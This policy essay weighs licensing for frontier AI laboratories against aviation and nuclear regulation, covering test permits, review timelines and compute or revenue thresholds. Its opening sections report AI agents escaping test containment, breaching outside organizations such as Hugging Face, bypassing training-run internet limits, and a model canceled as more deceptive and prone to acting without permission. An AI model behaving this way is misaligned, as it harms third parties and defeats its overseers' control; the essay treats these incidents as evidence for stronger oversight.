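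Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. The models were an internal model, the commercial model Opus 4.7, and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did not reach its first outside users until 9 June, so any test of it before then involved an unreleased model.

In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the paused models. OpenAI canceled Astra's release separately, because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without a user's permission. The company still hoped to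 train later models from the same base, so canceling the release did not end the model's use.

The table compares the three kinds of permission that might have applied.

| Incident | Released at the time? | Approval at release | Laboratory license | Test permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: research prototype | No, and OpenAI never planned to | No application to refuse | Covers alarms and response | Covers the evaluation |
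| Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, with stronger safeguards | Covers the product, not the test | Covers alarms and response | Covers the evaluation |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Mixed | Covers only what customers use | Covers how staff set up tests | Covers the test setup |
| OpenAI's September training run | No | Too late | Covers network security | Only if it extends to training |

### Which license could have helped

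Approval at release would probably have helped the least. OpenAI would not have sought release approval for the prototype. GPT-5.6 had just been through the government's informal review of June and July, the closest thing to release approval in the United States. Officials were considering who could use the model, which had little to do with how OpenAI would test it with its safeguards turned down.

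A license for the laboratory would have covered every incident, and much of what went wrong at OpenAI in July was organizational. Some staff had seen the danger, but the people who could have acted on it didn't know enough. The license could have required the company to report every containment failure to one named person with the power to stop the tests.

A license could also have guaranteed outsiders access to investigate what happened. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, needed OpenAI's cooperation to spend six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had also chosen not to disclose an earlier episode in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*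 (2026). The company later said it had not considered this a security incident. With a license, the regulator would decide what a laboratory has to report.

A test permit would have suited the July break-in best, but an ordinary one might not have prevented it. OpenAI believed that its test environment was highly isolated, and an official reading its application would probably have agreed. A more useful permit would have been suspended whenever an agent got out of its assigned area, until someone outside the project had established why. Strictly enforced, this rule would have stopped the tests in late May, on 27 June or in early July, all before the attack on Hugging Face. This is easier to see in hindsight, and someone at OpenAI would still have had to recognize the breach and report it.

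A reviewer could also have asked what the agents would do when they got stuck, given how many tasks no model had ever solved. The FAA can worry less about this because a test airplane doesn't look for ways around its flight restrictions. An AI permit should therefore require a laboratory to attack its own containment before relying on it. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its training environment.

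The September incident shows why a laboratory should need the permit before it finishes a model. If the permit covered only formal evaluations, the laboratory could give an agent the same tools and opportunities to do harm during training without needing permission.

### Proposals that start before release

The bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would not regulate internal use, but several proposals from 2026 would cover earlier stages. The FRONTIER Act's emergency order covers development and internal use, but it would probably not have stopped the July tests, because the Secretary of Commerce would have had to know about them and find an imminent catastrophic risk. The Act's regular outside checks on a laboratory's monitoring would have been more likely to stop them.

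In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI and 19 other organizations asked for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". They complained that laboratories had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. But they didn't ask Congress to require a permit for each training run.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case like those for British reactors, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

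卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone outside the team that wrote the case writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then examine the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. But by November OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

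This is close to staged licensing, except that OpenAI gives itself permission. Its executives can change the procedure or act against its purpose under commercial pressure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, points out that OpenAI's later proposal for industry-wide capability limits did not specify who would enforce them.

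OpenAI's older rules also show how a badly placed trigger can leave a danger uncovered. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level, but requires them during development, whatever the release plans, only for a model at the "Critical" level. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical in cybersecurity, so that rule did not require safeguards during its development. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers California and EU requirements, applies only in some cases to models in internal use.

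In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block deployment, but by 30 November he also wanted companies to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he would also let the government block training if a model's capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

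### The objection that this would license research

A release is a fairly clear event, but research is a continuous series of experiments, most of them small and many unsuccessful. If a laboratory needed permission for each one, officials would decide which ideas it could try. Lorica raises the problem of defining what a pause on recursive self-improvement would ban, asking whether it would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results.

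The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September, has a similar difficulty. It would pause advanced AI development until Congress created a federal safety agency. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured systems without authorization. OpenAI's models did that in July, and few people would call them superintelligent. The ban could therefore cover products already on sale, unless a model had to meet several of the criteria together.

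Permits could also discourage useful tests. Laboratories test for hacking ability partly to learn which safeguards a product needs, and Lorica points out that researchers need realistic environments for these tests. A company that had to wait for official approval before every test might run fewer of them and know less about the model it was selling. Even without a regulator involved, raising security standards after July caused "great cost and delays" to OpenAI's research, according to the company.

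The reply is that a test permit can regulate how a laboratory runs an experiment without regulating what the experiment studies. An engineer with an experimental certificate can try an unusual wing, as long as the airplane stays over the ocean. An AI laboratory could need a permit when it lets a frontier model run code or use tools before clearing it for ordinary use, or with its usual safeguards turned down. An inspector could check these conditions without a definition of self-improvement. The regulator could also include standing permission for a whole class of tests in the laboratory's license, so that researchers would apply again only for riskier tests.

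Nuclear law has a precedent for this lighter approach. The Atomic Energy Act directs the NRC to regulate research reactors only as much as safety and security require, and to allow "widespread and diverse research and development". Universities have run reactors under that instruction for decades. Congress could give an AI regulator the same instruction.

Internal use is harder to separate from research, because employees may use a new model all day to write the code for the next one. But a laboratory could ask for permission once per model rather than once per task. OpenAI has already gathered the kind of evidence a regulator might want. After a model took unwanted actions during internal use, OpenAI replayed some of those cases with new monitoring and checked what the monitoring missed before resuming use of the model. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity, but a regulator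 would want someone else to judge that.

Permits of this kind assume that a laboratory can contain the model it is testing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict the scale of training itself, because they think premature superintelligence could kill everyone. Amodei disagrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and saying that AI can be built safely if companies slow down enough. If containment works, the important permission comes when a model first gets tools. If containment would fail against a sufficiently capable model, the regulator would have to refuse permission before pretraining, when the model does not yet exist.

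## Review times and release cycles

Licensing means waiting for a decision, and AI laboratories replace their products much faster than Boeing or reactor vendors do. The NRC took six years to certify one small reactor, while OpenAI released five leading models between February and September 2026.

### How long airplanes and reactors wait

Boeing launched the 737 MAX 10, a new version of an existing airplane, in June 2017 and first flew it four years later. The FAA certified it on 20 October 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). Certification came more than nine years after the launch.

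Under the eCFR's *§ 21.17 Designation of applicable regulations*, an application to certify a new airliner design lasts five years, or longer if the FAA agrees at the start. The FAA can take longer than that to decide, but the manufacturer must then apply again or extend the application, and an extended application must meet the standards in force on a date no more than five years before the certificate is issued. This stops manufacturers from getting new airplanes approved under very old standards. An AI regulator would need a much shorter limit, because a dangerous-capability test from 2021 would be almost useless for assessing a model from 2026.

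The reactor company NuScale applied for certification of its design on 31 December 2016, and the final rule, the NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023), came out on 19 January 2023. World Nuclear News' *US regulator completes first SMR design certification rulemaking* dates the end of the technical review to August 2020 and the commissioners' vote to July 2022. About two-fifths of the six years came after the technical review, partly because the NRC certifies a standard design by issuing a regulation, with public comment. By the time the rule came out, NuScale had raised the output of each reactor module from 50 to 77 megawatts and had just applied for approval of the new version.

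*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a White House executive order from May 2025, directs the NRC to set itself fixed deadlines. It would have at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The NRC could pause a deadline only if the applicant was at fault. The order would enforce the deadlines by capping the hourly fees that the NRC can recover from applicants.

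The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. New hearing procedures came out in time, but *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that the main overhaul of reactor licensing was still a proposal on 11 September, ten weeks before the deadline.

Reviews have sped up anyway. The NRC took 14 months to approve construction of a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, four months less than it had planned (*NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026)). The plant still needs an operating license, so the 14 months leave out some of the work included in NuScale's six years and the order's 18 months.

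### OpenAI's releases with a 30-day review

OpenAI's five releases came on 5 February, 5 March, 23 April, 9 July (GPT-5.6) and 3 September. The gaps between them were 28, 49, 77 and 56 days, an average of about 52.

If each model had needed a 30-day review, the period in both June's executive order and the later plan for an industry-funded reviewer, the effect would have depended on when the review started and what the laboratory did in the meantime. The table uses each model's actual release date as the day it was ready.

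| Actual release | Released after a 30-day review, while work on the next model continues | Released if work on the next model waits for approval | Start of a review during the last month of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | 7 March | 7 March | 6 January |
| 5 March | 4 April | 4 May | 3 February |
| 23 April | 23 May | 22 July | 24 March |
| 9 July | 8 August | 6 November | 9 June |
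| 3 September | 3 October | 31 January 2027 | 4 August |

In the second column every model is 30 days late, but the gaps between releases stay the same. The February model would reach customers two days after OpenAI had finished its replacement. In the third column the delays add up, and the fifth model arrives 150 days late. This would happen only if the law also required permission for training, because no laboratory would choose to work like that.

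If the regulator reviews each model during development, all five models come out on their original dates. But the laboratory would have to stop changing each model a month before release, unless the regulator had a rule, like the FAA's for minor changes, about which late changes restart the review.

An 18-month review of a model submitted on 5 February 2026 would end in August 2027. OpenAI released four successors in the first seven months, and at that pace it would have released about ten by the end of the review. Some would be modest updates, but few customers would still want the original.

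The length of a review also has to be judged against the product's life. An operating license for TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming would last 40 years, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*, so 18 months is less than 4 percent of that time. The same share of 52 days is two days. This comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because laboratories often keep selling a model after its successor appears. But the newest model earns the most, and Dean Ball complained about the June reviews on the grounds that a laboratory has only a few months before its competitors catch up. Leads used to last longer. Versions of GPT-4 stayed at the top of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, from May 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook them in March 2024.

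### Why reviews are slow

The nuclear and aviation figures combine at least four kinds of delay, so they should not be read as the time it takes to find out whether something is safe. These delays would not all affect AI equally.

The MAX 10 flew for more than 2,000 hours during certification. One airplane flying day and night could do that in 12 weeks, so flying time explains little of the five years between the first flight and the certificate. AI tests are easier to speed up because evaluators can run thousands of copies of a model at once, but people still have to decide what to test and what the results mean. Narrowing the review also saves time. TerraPower separated its reactor from the equipment that generates electricity, which let the NRC largely confine its safety review to the reactor (Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026)).

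Some reviews run late because the regulator is waiting for the applicant. In July and August 2026, the NRC sent questions to Orano, a French nuclear fuel company that wants to build a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee. The answers were due by the end of August, but Orano answered about half and asked for more time. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026) reports that the technical review will now end two months later than planned. Boeing's 777-9, due in 2020, is also late partly because its makers still have to modify an engine seal. Boeing can't finish the tests for flights far from an alternative airport until the FAA approves the change, according to a Russian news report, *Долгожданные Boeing 777-9 снова задерживаются* (2026).

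TerraPower did much better. It talked to the NRC for years before filing a 14,000-page application, which needed no revision. The technical review took less than 18 months, nine months less than the NRC had estimated. The official review time excludes those years of preparation, and an AI laboratory that releases a model every 52 days doesn't have years to prepare for each review. But it could agree on a format for its evidence with the regulator once and reuse it for each model.

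The NRC has too few staff and is losing them unusually fast, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell complaining that the agency has lost its "most experienced folks". The NRC still decided quickly on Clinch River despite the losses, but experienced staff matter more when an application runs into problems.

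A deadline makes understaffing more dangerous. If a model could go on sale whenever the regulator failed to decide within 30 days, an agency with too few experts would approve models by default. If the model had to stay off the market until the regulator decided, the shortage would amount to a ban. Capping the regulator's fees, as the nuclear order does, avoids both results but takes money from an agency that is already behind.

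The NRC's review of Orano's plant was supposed to be quick because the plant resembled one that Orano's predecessor had planned in Idaho. The NRC has since found fewer similarities than it expected, and it is still waiting for a document that compares the two in detail. AI laboratories could submit such a comparison with every model. This would save a lot of time where only a tool or a filter had changed. It would be less reliable for a new frontier model, because training can produce abilities that the previous model didn't have, and regulators most need to examine those abilities.

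Some delay comes from procedure rather than these causes. Contested NRC hearings often took years, partly because they began only after the staff had finished the technical review. Under the new procedures, a hearing starts during the review, and the NRC's general counsel says it will never be the slowest step (The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026)). This saves time without removing a check, and starting an AI review during development would do the same.

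Other reforms do remove checks. A rule published in November would no longer require the NRC to send license renewals to its independent committee of safety experts, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). None of the newly approved reactors has operated yet, so it is too early to know whether the faster reviews are as good as the old ones.

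### Whether the pace is the problem or the purpose

Opponents of licensing argue that the timetable makes per-model approval unworkable. A slow regulator would keep customers on older models, which may have weaker safeguards, while a fast one would have to skip the work that makes approval worth having. Laboratories would also submit improvements in batches, so the regulator would make fewer decisions, but each would be harder because it covered a bigger jump in capability.

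The other view is that releasing a frontier model every seven or eight weeks is itself the danger. Amodei's call to pace the frontier implies that laboratories are moving faster than anyone can check their work. The present release schedule is also partly a choice. Boeing would probably sell more versions of the 737 if it could change the design without FAA approval, but nobody considers that a reason to stop certifying airplanes. A license that made laboratories release fewer models, after more testing, would do what its supporters want.

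Delaying releases and slowing development call for different policies. A review at release delays customers' access to a model but not research, as the second column of the table shows. The laboratory would go on training the next model and could use the unapproved one internally, so the gap between what it has and what the public knows about would grow. Slowing development would mean requiring permission before training or internal use.

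OpenAI's record fits this. The government's involvement delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by 13 days, but the next model still came out 56 days after it, close to the average. One case proves little, but the dates show no sign that the delay slowed OpenAI's research.

Thirty days is also short compared with the delays laboratories now choose voluntarily. In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A licensing delay is useful if it gives evaluators a chance to find a dangerous flaw or network defenders a chance to repair their software, but it does little good if the application just sits in a queue. In either case, a competitor that needs no license gains 30 days.

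### If AI does more of the research

Laboratories are handing more of their research to their own models, which could shorten the release cycle further. If the average gap between releases fell by half, to 26 days, a regulator with one team reviewing a single laboratory's models, at 30 days each, would fall about four days further behind with every release. After a year, a new model would wait about seven weeks for its review to begin. A second team would clear the backlog, but each review would still take 30 days, so the next model would be ready before the review ended. Licensing the laboratory would avoid the queue because it would not require a new decision on every model.

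Release cycles may not get shorter, because computing power, the length of training runs and laboratories' own safety checks also limit how often laboratories can release a model. Faster research might instead produce larger improvements at the same intervals.

AI could speed up the review too. The 2025 nuclear order directs the NRC to use new technology to accelerate the testing and approval of reactor designs. An AI evaluator could write thousands of test tasks, read the records of every attempt and check a long application for contradictions. That would help most with analysis and staffing, and less when the regulator was waiting for the laboratory to fix something or when officials had to decide how much risk to accept.

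The laboratory would normally have the advantage, because it has more computing power than the regulator and can use models that nobody else has. A licensing law could require it to lend both to the evaluators. But because models tend to share weaknesses, the regulator would need to check its AI evaluators' findings against those of people and other companies' models.

### A timed pilot

The argument is hard to settle from nuclear and aviation figures, and the reviews of June 2026 were too improvised to help much. A timed pilot study would provide better evidence and could start without any power to block a release. Several laboratories would give evaluators a near-final version of each new model 30 days before its planned release. One team would report on the release date. A second team, working separately but with the same tests available from the start, would continue for another 60 days.

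Both teams would record the day they found each serious problem. They would also record whether they spent each day of the review testing, waiting for the laboratory, waiting for staff or computers, or deciding what a result meant. The laboratory would log every change it made after handing over the model. The organizers could include a few models with planted flaws.

If the longer review found almost nothing that the 30-day one had missed, and late changes rarely affected the results, speed would be a weak argument against per-model approval. If most of the time was spent waiting, the remedy would be more staff or better applications. But if the second team kept finding serious problems in the third month, no 30-day review could justify a general release. Legislators would then have to choose between slower releases and approvals limited to a few users while testing continued.

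## Where to draw the tiers

A regulator could also shorten the queue for licenses by asking less of the applicants who can do the least harm. The FAA doesn't put a hobbyist's drone through the tests it requires of an airliner, and the NRC regulates a university reactor more lightly than a power station. These tiers mostly depend on how many people an accident could hurt or how much energy it could release, whereas the tiers in AI law mostly depend on how much computing power a company used in training, a less direct measure of danger.

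### How aviation and nuclear power grade their rules

The FAA's drone rules are tied most directly to harm. A commercial drone under 55 pounds ordinarily needs no airworthiness certificate, but the rules for flying it over people depend on how hard it would hit them. In one category, a falling drone must not injure anyone more severely than a rigid object carrying 11 foot-pounds of energy, about that of a one-pound weight dropped from 11 feet. The next category allows 25 foot-pounds but bars flights over open-air crowds.

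Aviation rules sort airplanes mainly by number of seats. Part 23 of the rules divides light airplanes into four levels: up to one passenger, two to six, seven to nine, and 10 to 19. Larger airplanes generally fall under the stricter Part 25. For the smallest single-engine airplanes, FAA guidance has accepted a catastrophic failure once in a million flight hours, a thousand times more often than for an airliner.

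The type of operation matters too. The owner of a nine-seat turboprop can fly friends without an operating certificate but needs one to sell charter flights, and a scheduled airline has to meet stricter rules still. The turboprop could hurt as many people on a private flight as on a charter, but charter passengers are strangers who can't judge the pilot or the maintenance for themselves.

Aviation regulators grade each program on an airplane separately, by the worst effect its failure could have. The software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for a program whose failure could destroy the airplane, 26 for one whose failure would have only minor effects, and none for one that cannot affect safety.

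Nuclear law separates research reactors from power reactors by purpose, but they also differ in size. A large power reactor produces more than 3,000 megawatts of heat, while most university reactors produce no more than a megawatt or two. Emergency plans for a large power reactor cover people within about 10 miles, while those for a small university reactor may cover only its own site.

Inside a nuclear power plant, the requirements for each component depend on its role in safety. The quality assurance rules in Appendix B apply to safety-related equipment, but not to things like office lights. A voluntary NRC rule also lets a company sort components by how much they affect the plant's overall risk. A pump that is classified as safety-related but hardly affects that risk can then be exempt from most of Appendix B.

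The Energy Department assigns facilities to hazard categories by how far serious harm from an accident could reach. An accident at a Category 1 facility could seriously harm people outside the site. At Category 2 the serious harm would stay on the site, and at Category 3 it would stay close to the accident. Officials can consider the material's form and how easily it could escape, as well as its amount. Plutonium in a container built to survive a fire is less dangerous than the same amount as loose powder.

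### The thresholds for AI

Training compute measures neither the number of people involved nor the energy released. Using it to set tiers would be like grading airplanes by how many hours the factory spent building them. That would separate a Boeing from a Cessna, but it would put a 200-seat airplane that was quick to build in too low a tier.

The EU AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes it does if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and a company above it can contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A lower tier for ordinary general-purpose models starts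 at 10^23 operations (SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025)).

Three American state laws use the same two tiers: *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025), the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). A company that trains a model with 10^26 operations or more must publish basic information about it and report serious incidents. If the company also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish and follow a safety framework, and in Illinois it will need an annual audit from 2028.

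The House discussion draft of June 2026 would add a lower revenue threshold (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Companies with revenue of $50 million or less would be fully exempt. Those between $50 million and $500 million would publish transparency reports and report incidents, but only larger companies would need a framework and audits (ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*).

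| Rule | Training compute | Company test | How the line can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Above 10^25, as a presumption | None | The Commission can amend it |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Above 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue for the fuller duties | A state department advises the legislature every year |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Above 10^26 | Same as California | A new state office recommends changes |
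| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Above 10^26 | Same as California | A state agency recommends changes |
| S. 2938 (Senate bill) | Above 10^26 | None | A federal rule plus a joint resolution of Congress |
| House discussion draft | Above 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue, with more duties above $500 million | A federal office recommends changes every year |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Above 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | An agency reviews the criteria every year |

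Most of these texts set a fixed number in the statute and let officials recommend a better one. California considered letting its attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Legislators removed that authority and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In November 2026, Ziosi and her co-authors still listed which companies to cover among California's open questions.

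The compute thresholds look similar but cover different developers. SB 53 applies to someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model, so a startup that fine-tunes another company's open-weight model with a little computing power should be exempt. The same startup could be covered by S. 2938, which has no revenue test and counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system for commercial use as a developer.

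New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. This resembles the lighter regulation of research reactors, but a small reactor is safer because it contains less radioactive material. A model trained at a university would be no safer than an equally capable one trained at an AI laboratory.

### One model under seven tests

The usual estimate of training compute is:

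operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A parameter is one of the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only the active ones.

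Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

The company earned $300 million last year, all from AI, and spent $1.2 billion on AI research. Its model is above the EU's threshold. The company also falls within Anthropic's framework because of its research spending. None of the five American laws and bills in the table would cover the model, since all of them start at 10^26.

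If the company later trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, S. 2938 would apply in full. The three states and the House draft would put the company in their lower tiers because its revenue is below $500 million. In California it would have to publish the model's intended uses and report serious incidents, but would not need a safety framework.

Reinforcement learning could also push the original model over the American threshold, because the state laws count the operations it uses. But the company would need another 7.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times what it used for the original training. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that industry observers estimated everything after pretraining at 10 to 20 percent of total training compute. At 20 percent, the model's total would reach only 3 × 10^25 operations.

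### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, an improvement of nearly threefold a year. The time it takes for the requirement to fall tenfold is:

years = log 10 ÷ log (yearly improvement)

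If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations will need 10^25 after 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold a year, this will take about 15 months. A capability that needed just over 10^26 operations when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 would fall below 10^25 in late 2027 at the slower rate and in January 2027 at the faster one. New York's RAISE Act also takes effect in January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

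Laboratories keep spending more on their largest models, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. France and Germany had already pushed to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change.

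Legislators should raise the threshold as training runs grow if they want to cover only the leading models, but lower it as algorithms improve if they want to cover every model that can help make a biological weapon. SB 53 covers only the leading models and directs officials to keep the definition at the frontier, although its findings state that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. S. 2938 would instead have the Energy Department produce a plan that accounts for better algorithms.

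A threshold that follows the frontier is easier on small companies, but setting one means assuming that abilities once considered dangerous become acceptable when they are cheap. That could be true of hacking, if network defenders have used the time to fix their software. It is harder to believe about the ability to make a pathogen that still has no vaccine.

Some legislators have tried measuring cost. New York's law originally covered only models that exceeded 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Suppose a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $70 million and the law no longer covers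 the model, although it is just as capable. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly avoids this by covering models that exceed either threshold.

### What training compute misses

Distillation is the clearest gap. A developer might spend 2 × 10^26 operations training a large model, then use its answers to train a 20-billion-parameter model on five trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 10^23 operations, far below every threshold for the most capable models, but it may keep much of the larger one's ability. Technology's Legal Edge reports that the EU's guidelines also count the original model's compute when a company makes a smaller variant. The state laws count the compute used for later changes to "a preceding foundation model". It is unclear whether that includes training a new model on an old one's answers, and a developer who distills a competitor's model may not know how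 much compute the original used.

Reinforcement learning is a problem even for laws that count its operations toward the threshold, because it can improve a model far more per operation than pretraining can. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. They also say a compute rule would have to specify whether the total includes operations used to write synthetic training data or a failed run that engineers restarted from an earlier point, and when training ends for a model that keeps learning after release. States could decide these points differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and not in another.

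Training compute also excludes the computation used to run a model after it is trained. The 200-billion-parameter model needs about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces. A short answer of 1,000 tokens takes 4 × 10^14, and a long attempt at a hard problem, with a million tokens of reasoning, takes a thousand times as much. The longer attempt may succeed where the short one fails, but the training figure is the same. S. 2938 defines "computing power" to include the resources used to run a model, but its threshold counts only those used in training.

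Training compute also does not depend on how many agents a laboratory runs or what they can access. One agent in a locked-down test and 10,000 agents with internet access have the same training compute if they use the same weights.

Compute still has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. SB 53 directs California's officials to prefer definitions that companies can apply in advance, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first criterion fairly well, but it is hard for outsiders to verify because the best evidence is usually the laboratory's own records.

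### Capability, company size and hazard

A capability trigger would depend on what the model can do. Anthropic suggests adding one as dangerous models become cheaper to train. It would cover a capable distilled model and exempt a large but harmless one. But nobody can apply it before training, and a model that shows no dangerous ability in tests may still have it. The trigger also measures only how much damage a model could do, not how many people it could reach or what it is connected to. Keeping a capable model on an isolated computer reduces the risk, somewhat as a fireproof container does for plutonium.

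A company trigger is much easier to check, because accountants already audit revenue. Revenue also gives a rough idea of how many people use a company's products. But it doesn't account for people who could be harmed without using them, like people on the ground in a plane crash. Hugging Face, for example, was not using OpenAI's models when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026.

A revenue test also misses a laboratory that raises billions from investors before it sells anything. In California such a company would be in the lower tier however dangerous its internal models were. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to retain a licensed verifier would have the same gap, because it would apply only to companies that meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. Anthropic's framework closes the gap by covering companies that meet either a revenue threshold or a research spending threshold.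 Anthropic had earlier proposed thresholds on the order of $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending (PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*). Its newer revenue threshold would exempt more small companies.

A hazard-level trigger is based on how many people could be hurt, as in the Anthropic draft bill that Baker Botts describes. The state laws use the same figure, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but require the harm to come from a single incident. A model that contributed to 60 separate attacks, each killing one person, would not meet that threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the House draft leaves out the single-incident requirement. Leaving it out seems better for software that thousands of people can misuse separately.

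In principle, a hazard level is the closest match to the Energy Department's categories. But the department can calculate how far a release would spread, while nobody can reliably forecast deaths from an AI model. A hazard level therefore makes more sense as a trigger for an emergency order, when there is evidence about a particular danger, than for deciding which companies must apply for a license.

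### Counting exposure directly

The best existing measure of exposure is in the EU's rules for designating models below the compute threshold. Annex XIII of the AI Act lets the Commission consider how many registered users a model has, how autonomously it can act and which tools it can use. A model is presumed to have a large effect on the European market if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU are registered users. Officials can count or inspect most of these factors, as they can the seats on an airplane.

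A licensing regulator could build on that list by asking how many agents a laboratory runs at once, which outside systems those agents can change without a person's approval, and whether the laboratory could shut all the agents down. The count would have to include agents in training and testing, because the incidents of summer 2026 did not involve customers.

Suppose a university runs the model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 operations on a computer with no network connection, a million people use it as a chat assistant, and 10,000 agents use it to manage equipment at power companies. Any compute threshold would put all three uses in the same tier. A revenue test would probably rank the chat assistant highest, while a test based on the number of agents and what they control would rank the use at power companies highest.

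Exposure can't be the only test, since a spelling checker with a billion users is not dangerous. The tiers would have to combine exposure with what the model can do, as the Energy Department combines the amount of plutonium with the chance that it escapes. Compute and research spending would still be useful for deciding which companies must provide these figures. A low threshold like Anthropic's 10^25 would do little harm for this purpose, because a company that crossed it would only have to answer questions.

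Counting also stops working once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, because nobody can then know how many copies are running or what they are connected to. The regulator would have to put an open-weight model in the highest exposure tier and base its decision on capability alone.
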